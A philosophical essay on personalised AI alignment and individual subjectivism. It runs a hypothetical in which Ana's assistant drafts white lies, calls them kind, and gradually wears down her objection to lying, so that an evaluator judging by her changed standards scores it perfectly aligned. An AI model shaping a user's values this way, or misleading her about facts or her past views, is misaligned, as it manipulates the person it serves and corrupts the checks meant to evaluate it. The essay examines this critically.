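# When a personal AI assistant changes the moral standards it is meant to follow

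## Aligning an assistant to its user's own moral standards, and how the circularity arises

A personal AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write messages, manage plans and give advice for one person. The field of AI alignment tries to make such systems act reliably according to human values. People disagree about moral questions, so the field has to decide whose values an assistant should follow. One answer is personalised alignment, in which each assistant acts on its own user's values instead of one set of values for everyone.

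An assistant that talks with someone every day can affect what she approves of. If we then judge the assistant by what she approves of, the judgement is circular, because the assistant's own conduct has helped to determine the standard. This is a problem for anyone who favours personalised alignment. It is harder for people who think that moral truth itself depends on the individual's attitudes, since they seem to have no further standard against which to check the change.

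### Individual subjectivism

Individual subjectivism is the view that an individual's attitudes make a moral claim true or false. In the simplest version, the individual is whoever makes the claim. Suikkanen's *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* separates and names the two parts of a definition given by the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau. Normative Subjectivism is the view that an act is right just in case the person judging it approves of it. Metaethical Subjectivism is the view that moral judgements report the judge's own attitudes. On this view, someone who says "lying is wrong" is asserting that she disapproves of lying, and her assertion is true if she does.

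The metaethical claim entails the normative one, but not vice versa. Wrongness could be a distinct property that cannot be defined in terms of attitudes, and acts could still have that property because the judge disapproves of them. The argument for personalised alignment needs only the normative claim, so an advocate need not accept the metaethical claim about what "wrong" means.

This helps the advocate somewhat, since according to Suikkanen almost everyone thinks Metaethical Subjectivism is untenable. If moral claims only report the speaker's own attitudes, two people who argue about whether lying is wrong aren't contradicting each other. We would also be nearly infallible about morality, because we are seldom wrong about what we disapprove of. The normative claim faces a separate problem, since it is hard to believe that my coming to disapprove of an act could make it wrong. Prinz (2006)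 nevertheless defends a related view in *The emotional basis of moral judgments*. He argues that to judge something wrong is to have a sentiment of disapprobation towards it, though he ties badness to a community's reactions rather than one person's.

The word "individual" matters here because personalised alignment requires moral truth to vary from person to person, as well as to depend on minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates mind-dependence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but its price would rise if we all thought it was worth more. Yet the price does not vary from one person to the next. If moral truth worked like the price, it would depend on minds, but there would still be one set of truths for every assistant to follow.

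### The argument, and the premise it needs

With the view in place, the argument goes like this:

1. An act is right just in case the person judging it approves of it.
2. People approve of different things, so an act can be right by one person's attitudes and wrong by another's.
3. No single set of moral standards is therefore true for every user, and a developer who gives every assistant the same set will give some users an assistant whose standards are false for them.
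4. An assistant ought to act on what is true for its user.
5. So each assistant ought to act on its own user's moral attitudes.

Step 1 comes from subjectivism, step 2 comes from ordinary observation, and step 3 follows from the two, but step 4 does not follow from any of them. On the version of subjectivism above, in which the speaker's attitudes settle the matter, a developer who disapproves of all lying speaks truly in saying that lying is wrong for everyone. The same is true if the developer says that no assistant ought to lie for its user, whatever the user thinks about lying. Step 4 is itself a moral claim, so under subjectivism it is true for people who approve of assistants that defer to their users and false for people who don't.

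Suikkanen mentions an alternative version on which an act is wrong only for the agent, and only if the agent disapproves of it. This gets closer to the conclusion. If a user reads a draft and presses send, the message is plausibly her act, and whether it is wrong depends on her attitudes. But it is less clear whose act it is when the assistant answers her mail unsupervised. The recipient may also have different attitudes, which make no difference on this version.

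The same gap appears in the old debate about relativism and tolerance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* distinguishes the thesis that moral truth is relative to some group of people from the normative position that we should tolerate people we disagree with. People often hold both views, but a theory of what makes moral claims true does not by itself imply that anyone should defer to anyone else.

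In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe software that takes the user's own moral principles as input and works out which option fits them best. Its advice about what the user ought to do is therefore conditional on those principles. They call the design relativist and defend it as a way to respect people's autonomy as moral judges, although they say they consider ethical relativism indefensible. They also want "moral filters" that stop the advisor from recommending killing or stealing to any user.

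Pluralism is another reason to align an assistant to its user's own moral standards. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, start from the observation that much of what people ask a language model, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend, has no single correct answer, yet standard training makes the model behave the same way for everybody. This does not commit them to a view about moral truth, so the circularity remains even if subjectivism is false, although the available replies to it change. For example, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) hope that their advisor might become "perhaps even persuader" and move its user towards more objectivist moral codes. They can call that progress because they think there is something for the user to get right. It is much harder to see what a subjectivist could mean by progress, at least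 in the simple version of the view.

### How an assistant learns what its user approves of

To act on someone's standards, an assistant needs an internal estimate of them. I will call this estimate its value model, though it need not be a separate component.

 The evidence for it comes from several places.

The simplest source of a user's standards is what she states. ChatGPT has a field for "custom instructions", and Gemini has one for "personal context". A questionnaire can collect this information more systematically. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use one with 57 short descriptions of a person. The user rates from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to her, and the answers yield a score for each of 19 values, relative to her own average. When a request comes in, a language model marks each value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1). The system multiplies each value's score by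 its relevance and steers the reply towards the two values with the highest products. They tested this on 152 profiles, picked for diversity from a representative American sample of 959 people. It matched users' priorities better than giving the model demographic data or the whole profile. The method rests on the psychological premise that values are stable across situations.

Memory is a second source. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day experiment in which 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships. In one condition, the model received a running summary of each participant's earlier sessions, which the researchers regenerated at the end of every day. The model's information about the user therefore came from conversations it had already taken part in.

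Ratings and choices need more interpretation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, and the developer fits a numerical reward function to their comparisons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the assumption that usually lies behind such inferences, known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

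The probability that a person makes choice c rises with the expected value, E[U(c)], that she places on its outcome. The number β measures how closely her choices follow her values. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always choosing the option she values most. Suppose a user choosing between a blunt draft and a softened one sends the softened one nine times in ten. The ratio of the probabilities is 9, so β times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2 in favour of softening. The figure would be the same whether she endorsed the softened draft or was just tired. Using the formula also assumes that U existed before the choices and stayed the same while she made them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this assumption. They argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values, and that once a person's preferences change, it becomes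 unclear what alignment with her means.

### A proposal for a personalised moral advisor

The most developed philosophical proposal of this kind is iSAGE (individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics), which Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*. They object that earlier designs for moral advisors, including the 2017 one, treat personal morality as static, although people's values change. iSAGE would be a language model that developers fine-tune on one person's material to make a "digital ethical twin". The user would choose the material, such as her reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas, and perhaps records of behaviour. When she asked for advice, iSAGE would tell her what sort of person makes the choices she has made, which values such a person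 puts first, and what that person would probably do now. It would also give its reasons and its degree of confidence, and she could reject the answer.

In their example, Alex cares about family and loyalty and has taken a job with long hours. iSAGE can see from her calendar and email that she is visiting her parents less often, and it suggests video calls. It can also tell her that family and loyalty have become less important to her relative to career and success over the past year, and let her decide whether she wants that change.

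These two responses rest on much the same evidence, but they conflict. If Alex still puts family first and is failing to live up to it, iSAGE should remind her. If she now cares more about her career, the reminder holds her to a standard she no longer has. iSAGE can't tell which is true from a calendar alone, and whichever interpretation it offers may help to make itself true, because if Alex hears that she now puts her career first, she may start to plan that way.

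Giubilini and colleagues recognise that choices both reveal and shape values. They call this a "circular dynamic" and suggest that help from outside the loop would be useful. But iSAGE would probably be inside the loop, because they envisage connecting it to continuing streams of data. Its advice would influence the user's choices, and those choices would become evidence about the user's values. They raise the worry, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer, that such a model could bias a person's development and produce self-fulfilling prophecies, but they leave it for further discussion. They acknowledge that the proposal is theoretical, since nobody had yet tested language models in this role when they wrote.

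### Ana's case

In a simpler example, Ana thinks it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings. Her assistant drafts her messages. When a friend asks what she thought of his first play, which bored her, the assistant writes that she loved it and adds a note to Ana calling this the kind reply. At first she rewrites such drafts, but one day she sends one in a hurry, and her friend is delighted. Over the months she rewrites fewer of them, and a year later she approves of small lies that spare people's feelings. An evaluator compares the assistant's drafts with Ana's standards, finds no mismatch, and scores the assistant as perfectly aligned.

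A year earlier, the same drafts would have scored badly. The assistant has not improved at all, and Ana has moved.

The assistant learns Ana's standards by building a value model from what she says and does. It also changes them through the drafts it offers and the words it uses to describe them. Either can happen without the other. A program that sorts Ana's mail by rules she wrote learns something of her standards but hardly changes them, while an advertising campaign may change her attitudes without any model of her. In Ana's case, evaluators can't credit a high score to accurate learning, as they would like to, because an assistant that had never learned her standards would get the same score if it kept producing white lies until she stopped minding.

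An assistant that misreads its user's moral standards may still push them in a consistent direction. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between language models, found that the models had value preferences of their own, towards universalism and self-direction, and that the effects of steering them towards other values often faded or reversed as a conversation went on. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show that real users would adopt the models' values. Finding out whether conversations with AI change people's moral attitudes takes experiments with people. Ana's story so far also doesn't show that the assistant did anything blameworthy. Influence here means any difference the assistant makes to how her attitudes develop, compared with how they would have developed without it, and a frank friend or a good novel might have changed her mind too.

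Giubilini and Savulescu came close to this difficulty in their discussion of the "bootstrapping problem". The user gives the advisor her own moral criteria, so she judges its advice by the same criteria that produced it. They reply that the advisor will sometimes give answers she finds counterintuitive, and that these will make her reflect on her criteria. This works for Ana in the first month, when the draft about the play seems wrong to her, but not a year later, because by then her sense of which drafts seem wrong has changed.

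### What exactly has changed?

"Ana now approves of the message" could describe three different changes, and it is easy to run them together.

Her factual beliefs may have changed. Perhaps she used to think her friend wanted criticism and has learned that he wanted company after a hard week. Giubilini and Savulescu give a simple example of someone who is committed to recycling but throws her cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it's made of. An advisor that tells her changes what she does without changing her commitment.

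She may instead apply the same standard differently. She still thinks it wrong to lie to spare feelings, but she no longer counts "what a night!" as a lie. People can misapply their own standards, as when someone with egalitarian principles lets racist intuitions distort a judgement, so applying a standard differently may correct an old mistake or introduce a new one.

Finally, the standard itself may have changed. One way to find out is to ask her the same question again, keeping the facts and the description fixed. For example, is it wrong to send a friend a reply you know is false, only to spare his feelings, when he wants the truth? If she said yes last year and says no now, neither new information nor a new reading of the word "lie" explains the difference.

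Only the last of these changes clearly alters the standards the assistant is meant to follow. Moral attitudes here are stable approvals and disapprovals of kinds of conduct, and a new belief about the friend can reverse her verdict on this one message without changing those attitudes. A subjectivist who tied rightness to the user's reaction to each act would have to say that the standards change with every new fact she learns, which would make ordinary information look like interference.

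Changes in how Ana applies her standard are the awkward case. In its note beside her draft, the assistant calls the lie kindness without arguing that lying is fine, which invites her to classify the message as kind rather than dishonest. If she accepts that once, her standard stays the same but she applies it to slightly less. If she accepts it for every small lie she is tempted to tell, she will no longer apply the standard to any of them, even though she can still say that it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings.

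## What happens to moral truth when the user's attitudes change

Suppose that Ana's standard itself has changed, and she now approves of the white lies she used to think wrong. On the simplest subjectivism, where a person's present attitudes decide what is right, the assistant then seems to have a defence:

1. What is morally true for Ana at any time depends only on her moral attitudes at that time.
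2. The assistant changed her attitude to white lies from disapproval to approval.
3. So the assistant changed what is morally true for her: white lies were wrong for Ana, and now they are right.
4. So, by the standard she has now, the assistant did nothing wrong.

None of these steps depends on how the assistant changed her attitudes. If the argument works, it works just as well for an assistant that lied to her or wore her down as for one that gave her good reasons.

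Step 2 is a factual claim, and the assistant's presence while Ana changed isn't enough to make it true. Her friend's delight contributed to the change, and she might have softened without any assistant. But an assistant could clearly cause a change that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that possibility is enough to raise the problem.

Step 1 is harder to assess, because "true for Ana" is ambiguous. It might mean that there are special moral facts that hold for Ana and not for other people, or just that Ana would speak truly if she made the claim. An old dispute between the philosophers G. E. Moore and Charles Stevenson shows how much this difference matters.

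### Can an act stop being wrong?

Moore objected in 1912 that subjectivism would allow the same act to change from wrong to right. He meant a particular act, since one lie may be wrong and another not if their consequences differ. Suppose Ana sent her hurried message about the play last March. She disapproved of sending it then and approves of it now. If "wrong" just means "I disapprove of it", she can apparently say truly, "Sending that message was wrong in March, but it is right now." Moore thought it evident that nobody could truly say this about a single act in any ordinary moral sense of the words, so he concluded that the definition gets their meaning wrong.

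Stevenson replied in an essay that he later collected in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963). He noticed that Moore's inference needs an extra assumption, namely that the past tense applies to the attitude as well as to the act, so that "it was wrong" means "I used to disapprove of it". Against a subjectivist who accepts that assumption, Stevenson thinks the objection succeeds. But a subjectivist can say instead that moral words always refer to the attitudes the speaker has while speaking, and that the tense only dates the act. "It was wrong" then means "I now disapprove of that act, which happened earlier". Here is how Ana's statements come out on this reading:

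| When Ana speaks | What she says | What it means | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | "Sending it was wrong." | In March, I disapprove of sending it. | Yes |
| Now | "Sending it was right." | Now, I approve of sending it. | Yes |
| Now | "Sending it was wrong in March, but it is right now." | Now, I both disapprove and approve of sending it. | No |
| Now | "What I said in March was true." | In March, I did disapprove of sending it. | Yes |

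Her statement in March does not contradict her statement now, just as "I'm hungry" at noon does not contradict "I'm not hungry" at two. She also can never correctly say that the message changed from wrong to right.

A subjectivist can therefore reject step 3 as it stands. If Ana says today, "White lies were wrong until my assistant changed my mind", she speaks falsely, because she now approves of the earlier lies as well. The assistant changed her attitudes, and so changed which moral sentences are true when she says them. Similarly, "it's raining here" may go from true to false for someone who flies from London to Tokyo, though the flight doesn't change the weather in either city.

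Moore came to accept a good part of this. In his reply to his critics in *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (Schilpp, 1942), he imagines a man who disapproves of Brutus's stabbing Caesar at one time and approves of it at another. If subjectivism is true, the man could truly say "Brutus' action was wrong" at the one time and "Brutus' action was right" at the other. Moore had inferred that the action was therefore both right and wrong, and he now called that inference "a sheer mistake". Anyone who draws the conclusion is using "right" and "wrong" himself, so the words refer to his own attitudes, not those of the man he is quoting. Moore even allowed that Stevenson's wider view had as good a claim to be true as his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he soon returned to his old position and said he couldn't imagine what had induced him to consider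 leaving it.

Stevenson's reply depends on a claim about what moral words mean. An advocate of personalised alignment doesn't otherwise need that claim, and has reason to avoid it because so few philosophers accept it. But without it, she can't use the reply as it stands. If wrongness is a property in its own right, and the message has it because Ana disapproves, then the message apparently had this property in March and has since lost it, which is what Moore objected to. The advocate could answer that wrongness is always wrongness for a person at a time, so the message will always be wrong-for-Ana-in-March. On that view the message doesn't change, but Ana still doesn't know what to conclude when she asks simply whether she was wrong to send it.

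Step 1 also assumes that Ana has a settled attitude at every moment. Stevenson points out that someone trying to decide whether an act is right is usually trying to resolve conflicting attitudes, not describe his present one. Ana must have spent some of the year in this state, and during that time the simple theory had no clear verdict for her assistant to follow. That is also when a draft or a well-chosen word was most likely to sway her.

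### What this consistency costs

Someone who changes her mind about an act normally thinks that her earlier judgement was mistaken. An encyclopedia article, *Ethical Subjectivism*, uses this to restate Moore's objection in a form that Stevenson's point about tense doesn't answer. If you once said that Brutus was right and now say that he was wrong, you have to say that you were mistaken before. But on the simple theory Ana has nothing to take back, because what she said in March was as true as what she says now.

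Brian Weatherson's *Moral Subjectivism* (2003) gives an example of how strange this sounds. If "wrong" means "I disapprove of it", he ought to be able to say that a bigot spoke truly in calling homosexuality wrong, even though homosexuality is not wrong. English speakers hear that as a contradiction. Ana's version would be, "I spoke truly in March when I said that sending the message was wrong, although it wasn't wrong." In the comments under the post, Jimmy Doyle, who rejects this kind of subjectivism, suggests that a defender could call it an interesting result of the theory that such sentences only look contradictory. Weatherson grants that a subjectivist can say this, but he worries that a theory which overturns too many of our ordinary judgements about a subject may end up being about a different subject.

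He also raises a problem about reporting what people have said. Words like "I" and "here" normally take their reference from the person making the report. If "wrong" worked the same way, "In March I said that sending it was wrong" would mean that in March Ana said she disapproves of it *now*, a year later, which she did not say. This objection seems weaker to me. As one commenter noted, someone who loves oysters can correctly report that "Brian said that oysters are yukky", so a subjectivist could model "wrong" on "yukky" instead of "here".

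Moore noticed another problem. On Stevenson's view, "right" means something different each time someone uses it to judge an act, because each use refers to the speaker's attitude at that moment. If Ana called the message wrong on Monday and again on Tuesday, she would be making two different claims.

Stevenson does explain why Ana's two statements seem opposed. He thinks moral words have "emotive meaning", which lets speakers use them to change their hearers' attitudes. Two people "disagree in attitude" when they have opposed attitudes to something and at least one of them is trying to change the other's. So if Ana persuaded her sister in March that the message was wrong and now calls it right, her new statement undoes the effect of her earlier one, and her sister can fairly accuse her of going back on what she said.

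This is plausible when there are two people. It is less plausible for Ana on her own, because she can't now try to change the attitude she had in March, so Stevenson's definition doesn't obviously apply. Yet people often think "I was wrong about that" when nobody else is involved. Stevenson's account also makes the assistant's note calling the lie kind look like fairly ordinary moral talk, since people regularly use moral words to change attitudes, but it doesn't settle whether the note was manipulative.

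### Whose attitudes count

The circularity arises only if moral truth varies from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral subjectivism versus moral relativism* gives the example of a theory on which "X is good" means "Caesar approves of X". On that theory, an assistant that changed Ana's mind would not change what is good, because that depends on Caesar's approval.

If moral truth varies from person to person, we need to know whose attitudes settle a given question. The philosopher David Lyons distinguished two answers, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009) explains in terms of social groups. According to appraiser relativism, a moral judgement is valid if and only if it fits the norms of the group of the person judging. According to agent relativism, an act is right if and only if it fits the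 norms of the group of the person acting. Individual subjectivism replaces the group's norms with one person's attitudes. In the notes' example, Alice thinks Claudia's abortion was wrong and Barbara thinks it was not. An appraiser relativist can accept both judgements as valid, while an agent relativist considers only Claudia's standards.

The simple subjectivism in Ana's case is a form of appraiser relativism, in which a moral claim refers to the attitudes of the person making it. Suppose Ana's sister learns what has happened and disapproves of software that talks people out of their scruples. If she says that the assistant acted wrongly, she speaks truly, even though Ana's attitudes have changed. Her statement would become false only if the assistant changed her attitudes too, which could happen if the whole family uses the same assistant. Step 4 is only about Ana's standard, so it doesn't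 clear the assistant in general. Similarly, an evaluator doesn't have to score the assistant by Ana's present standards. Subjectivism allows him to use his own and to say truly that the assistant did something wrong.

The sister's claim, however, does not contradict Ana's and has no special authority. A neighbour who always found Ana's honesty tiresome can say just as truly that the assistant did well.

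Some relativists hold that the standard of the person *assessing* a judgement settles whether it is true. The definition in Francén Olinder (2016), *Some Varieties of Metaethical Relativism*, allows for this, since it counts anyone who "makes or assesses" a judgement as an appraiser. If the assessor's standard decides, Ana can say that her judgement in March was false, and so can think of herself as having been mistaken, as people ordinarily do. But once the assistant has changed her, she can also truly say that her old scruple was an error, and the assistant then appears to have corrected it. It is also controversial whether we gain much by giving up the simpler view that moral words get their content from the speaker's context. Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, considers two rivals to that view that are meant to give a better account of disagreement,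 and he argues that neither does.

Agent relativism faces a different problem, because the agent here is a program. If the assistant has no attitudes, it neither approves nor disapproves of anything, so on the individual version of the view nothing it does is right or wrong. Perhaps the tendencies it acquired in training count as attitudes. *Model vs. User* found that language models had value preferences of their own, but this falls far short of showing that they approve of anything. If such tendencies do count, the assistant acts rightly whenever it acts as its training disposes it to, and a developer could make any conduct right by training an assistant to favour it.

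We could use Ana's standards instead, because the assistant acts for her. This is natural enough for the message she sent in March. If the agent's attitude when she acts is what matters, sending it was wrong and will remain so, since she still disapproved when she pressed send. But the assistant also changed Ana's attitudes without being told to. We want to judge that too, and it would be strange to call it her act.

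The remaining candidates are the people behind the assistant, and their standards may well differ. Lyons noted that a person can belong to several groups with conflicting norms, in which case even agent relativism may have to accept conflicting judgements of one act. An assistant that one company trains, another sells and Ana instructs is at least as hard to assign to a single group.

There is also little reason to think that we can judge an assistant only if it has standards of its own. Gilbert Harman defended a form of agent relativism by pointing out that when we judge someone's conduct, we take his attitudes into account and avoid appealing to considerations that would not move him. Lyons replied that we might hold back because we can't influence the person, or because it seems unfair to judge him by standards he doesn't share. But a developer can influence an assistant by retraining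 it, and judging the assistant by standards it doesn't share is probably not unfair unless it has moral standards in something like the way a person does.

### Could the assistant lead Ana into moral error?

On the simplest form of subjectivism, if Ana sincerely approves of white lies, then "white lies are right" is true when she says it, however she came to approve of them. So bad influence can't lead her to think that wrong things are right, which is the usual worry about it.

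She could still misjudge her own attitudes. She might believe she is at ease with small lies when each one bothers her. Suikkanen thinks such mistakes are rare. They are also mistakes about whether she approves, so they don't show that her approval is itself mistaken.

The result is more troubling when an attitude rests on a factual mistake. *Ethical Subjectivism* describes a man named Jones who says that Britain ought to keep the death penalty because he wrongly believes that abolishing it would lead to more murders. According to the simple theory, he only means that the thought of keeping it arouses his approval. It does, so what he says is true, and he needn't withdraw it when he learns the facts. Suppose Ana came to approve of white lies because her assistant falsely told her that nearly everyone would rather hear a kind lie than an honest opinion. Her approval is real, so on the simple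 theory the assistant's deception has given her a true moral belief. If she discovers the deception and stops approving, she can then truly say that white lies are wrong, but not that her earlier moral judgement was mistaken. The article concludes that subjectivists must at least exclude attitudes that rest on ignorance or mistake, which takes them beyond the simple theory.

Some philosophers see an advantage in ruling out moral error. According to course notes from Pomona College on Bernard Williams's discussion of subjectivism, it makes sense to say that you are convinced gravity exists but could be mistaken. It sounds very odd to say the same about your conviction that racial discrimination is wrong, because it's hard to imagine what discovering the mistake would involve. The notes' author suggests that we may be more confident in our moral beliefs if morality is subjective, though he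 also thinks that being right must involve more than sincerely believing that you are.

The possibility of influence makes this second admission a little easier to understand. In March, Ana could have described in some detail how she might come to accept white lies because her assistant kept offering her softened drafts and calling them kind. She would have thought that she was getting worse rather than discovering a mistake.

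### Disapproving of the change in advance

A subjectivist can account for that thought. Stevenson's definition covers the future as well as the past, so "it will be wrong" means "I now disapprove of that act, which will happen later". So in March, Ana can truly say, "White lies will be wrong next year, even if I approve of them by then." Suikkanen describes a similar move by expressivists, who hold that moral claims express attitudes without reporting them. An expressivist can disapprove now of an act done in circumstances where her attitudes would be different, and she expresses this disapproval by saying that the act's wrongness doesn't depend on her attitudes.

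Ana can also disapprove of being changed. When she says in March, "It would be wrong for my assistant to talk me out of this," her statement is true. That claim is separate from her view of white lies, and she could believe it even if she were unsure about them, because she wants to make up her own mind.

This exposes a gap in step 4. Ana's approval of white lies doesn't imply that she finds nothing wrong with the assistant's conduct. A man can be glad he lost his faith and still resent the uncle who mocked him out of it. Likewise, Ana may now think white lies are fine and still say that her assistant should not have changed her mind about them. If so, the assistant did something wrong by her later standard.

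Under this argument, the assistant also doesn't have permission in advance. When it was writing the early drafts, Ana disapproved of white lies and would have disapproved of the assistant wearing down her objection to them, so an assistant that acted on her standards at the time would have stopped.

The reply fails once Ana's attitude to being changed has also shifted. Suppose she now says, "I was a prig, and it helped me to loosen up." She approves of white lies and also of the way she came to approve of them. Step 4 is then true, and she can't sincerely and truly say that the assistant wronged her. She can agree that what she said in March was true when she said it. But on the simple theory she learns from this only what her attitudes used to be, which by itself gives her no more reason to reconsider than having once liked different music.

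This could easily happen. If Ana is pleased with her new view, she has a motive to think well of how she got it, and the assistant can encourage her by describing the change as growth. Or she might first come to welcome the assistant's opinions on moral questions in general, and then be less likely to object when they changed her mind about lying. If both attitudes shifted a little with every draft, there might never be a time when she accepted white lies but still minded how she had come to accept them.

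In March, Ana could have tried to guard against this by also disapproving of anything that would weaken her objection to being changed. But the assistant could change that attitude too, and adding further layers doesn't help, since on the simple theory each attitude counts only while she has it. Her sister can still truly say that the assistant did wrong, but whether Ana ought to listen to her sister is another moral question, and its answer also depends on Ana's present attitudes. A subjectivist who wants Ana's March attitudes to have any authority over her present ones needs a different version of the theory, such as one that fixes moral truth by the attitudes people actually have, or one that appeals to the attitudes they would have under better conditions.

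## Versions of subjectivism that fix or idealise the attitudes

Both kinds of theory still make moral truth depend on attitudes, but not only on Ana's attitude at the moment. An assistant could therefore interfere in two ways. It could change whether "white lies are wrong" is true when Ana says it, or it could leave the truth alone and make it harder for her to find out.

### What "actually" adds

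Rigidified subjectivism puts the word "actually" into the truth condition:

*An act is wrong, in any situation Ana describes, if and only if she actually disapproves of acts of that kind.*

Philosophers use "actually" here in a technical sense that is close to the ordinary one. Suppose a child says, "If I were taller than I actually am, I could reach the shelf." We imagine her at a different height, but "actually" still refers to her real height. Without that reference, we would have to imagine a child who is taller than herself. In the same way, when Ana imagines a life in which she approves of white lies, the attitude that counts is still the one she has in her real life.

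Some subjectivists define values as the things we are "actually" disposed to value. They add the word because our psychology could have been different. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis's point that we might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze" above all else. It seems wrong to conclude that those things would then have been values. A subjectivist can avoid this conclusion by tying value to our actual dispositions, so that the people in Lewis's example would value things that have no value. Koons finds the same move in David Wiggins, who ties goodness to the propensities we actually have.

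This gives Ana a good answer if she asks in March, "Would white lies be right if I approved of them?" The answer is no, because she disapproves of them and the approval is only imaginary. Stevenson's point about tense dealt similarly with past and future acts, and rigidifying extends it to acts in situations that never arise.

But the assistant changes Ana in the actual world, so her disapproval in March and her approval a year later are both actual. If "actually disapproves" means "disapproves at the time of speaking", then Ana speaks truly a year later when she calls white lies right, just as she did on the simple theory. She can even add, "They would have been right if my assistant had never changed my mind", because "actually", which was meant to keep her old standard fixed, now fixes the new one.

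### Choosing a date

To keep the old standard in force, the theory needs a date as well:

*An act is wrong, in any situation and at any time, if and only if Ana actually disapproved of acts of that kind in March.*

Under this version, nothing the assistant does after March can change what is true. If Ana says a year later that white lies are right, she is mistaken. If she comes to see this, she can say she was mistaken, which the simple theory didn't allow.

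The assistant can still affect whether Ana sees it. She has to rely on her memory and on records to find out what she disapproved of in March, and the assistant keeps many of those records. If she asks it what she used to think about lying, it might show her the drafts she rewrote, or it might say that she has always cared about kindness. The second answer could be true and still mislead her.

A harder problem is explaining why Ana's attitudes in March should matter. Her attitudes the day before she installed the assistant are a sensible baseline for measuring its influence on her, but they don't therefore have to be the standard of right and wrong. It would be strange if different acts had been wrong just because she installed it five years later.

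Her parents, friends and school had already influenced the attitudes she had in March, as had whatever software she used before. Suppose the company replaces her assistant with a new model in April and takes that as the new date. The new model must then follow whatever standards the old one left her with, including any it instilled by flattering her. An earlier date would have influences before it too, and if we go back far enough we reach a child with hardly any moral standards.

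A subjectivist might reply that some influences are acceptable and that we should pick a date before the bad ones started. But if "bad" means "morally bad", we need to know the moral truth before we can pick the date whose attitudes are supposed to determine it.

The same difficulty arises for whole societies. *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020), a paper on this strategy, begins from the thought that slavery was wrong when many people accepted it and would stay wrong if everyone came to accept it again. It treats both claims as part of our ordinary notion of morality. Fixing the standard to today's attitudes gives the right answer about the future, but fixing it to the attitudes of a time when most people accepted slavery gives the wrong one, and a subjectivist can't reject that date just because people then had the wrong attitudes.

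The dated theory also fails to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Perhaps Ana was too hard on people in March, and she learned to be gentler when a friend fell ill. On that theory, she is now mistaken, just as she would be if an assistant had worn her down.

### Whether fixing the attitudes makes morality objective

Even without the problem of dates, it is doubtful that rigidifying gives subjectivists as much as it seems to. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general form of the accounts in question:

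x is P if and only if, for any being i of sort B, if i met x under conditions C, i would respond in manner R.

For wrongness, P is being wrong and R is something like disapproval. Rigidifying ties the account to the responses that beings of sort B actually have. Wrongness then stays the same in every situation we describe, but which acts count as wrong still depends on the responses we happen to have. In another possible life, the assistant persuaded Ana in February. When she says "actually" in that life, the word refers to the attitudes she has there. Each Ana can truly say, in her own sense of the word, that the other has the wrong view of white lies. Only one of them is real, but otherwise neither has any advantage over the other.

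Lewis seems to have taken this worry seriously. Koons quotes him as saying that rigidifying is a "trick" that does more to stop us expressing the worry than to remove it. We wanted to know whether our values could have been different, and we have adopted a way of talking in which the answer is always no.

Woods (2018), in *Footing the Cost (of Normative Subjectivism)*, pairs a circumstance, c, with a system of norms, n. We can judge another circumstance, c′, by our own norms, which gives the pair ⟨c′, n⟩, or by the norms that c′ itself gives rise to, which gives ⟨c′, n<sub>c′</sub>⟩. A claim is "evaluatively" universal if it holds in every circumstance by our norms, and "ontically" universal if it holds in every circumstance by that circumstance's own norms. "Kicking dogs is wrong" can be evaluatively universal without being ontically universal. So Woods, who defends subjectivism, accepts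 only that people whose norms permitted kicking dogs would have reason to do it from their own point of view. He needn't accept that kicking dogs would be fine if our norms permitted it.

Woods applies the distinction to circumstances that contain whole communities, but we can also apply it to one person at two times. The lies Ana tells next year are wrong by her March norms but fine by the norms she will have next year. Woods argues that subjectivists can accept the second kind of contingency because we judge others, argue with them and plan for imaginary cases by our own norms anyway. That seems right about imaginary cases, but it is less reassuring when the other norms will become Ana's own, because she will then judge and plan by them.

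He also relies on an idea from Philippa Foot, which he says he won't argue for directly, that our moral outlook couldn't change much without a radical departure from ordinary humanity. This is plausible about cruelty, which few people could come to approve of by reading drafts of messages, but much less so about white lies. Decent people already disagree about white lies, so Ana could change her view of them and still be an ordinary person.

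*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of what fixing reference achieves, and supports Timothy Williamson's reply to Sharon Street. Street objected to a form of moral realism on the grounds that other communities could have used "good" for a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would determine whose use was better. Williamson replies that both communities might still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. The only thing that depends on us is which property our word picks out, and that is true of every word.

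If this is right, what Ana says in March and what she says a year later may both be facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, though about different properties. But the assistant has to write one message or the other. It can know that lying has the property Ana called "wrong" in March, and lacks the one she now calls "wrong", without knowing which property to avoid.

### What Ana would value if she could fully imagine it

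In dispositional theories, what is valuable depends on what a person *would* value under good conditions. Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989) each contributed a paper on the idea to *Dispositional Theories of Value*, though they did not fully agree.

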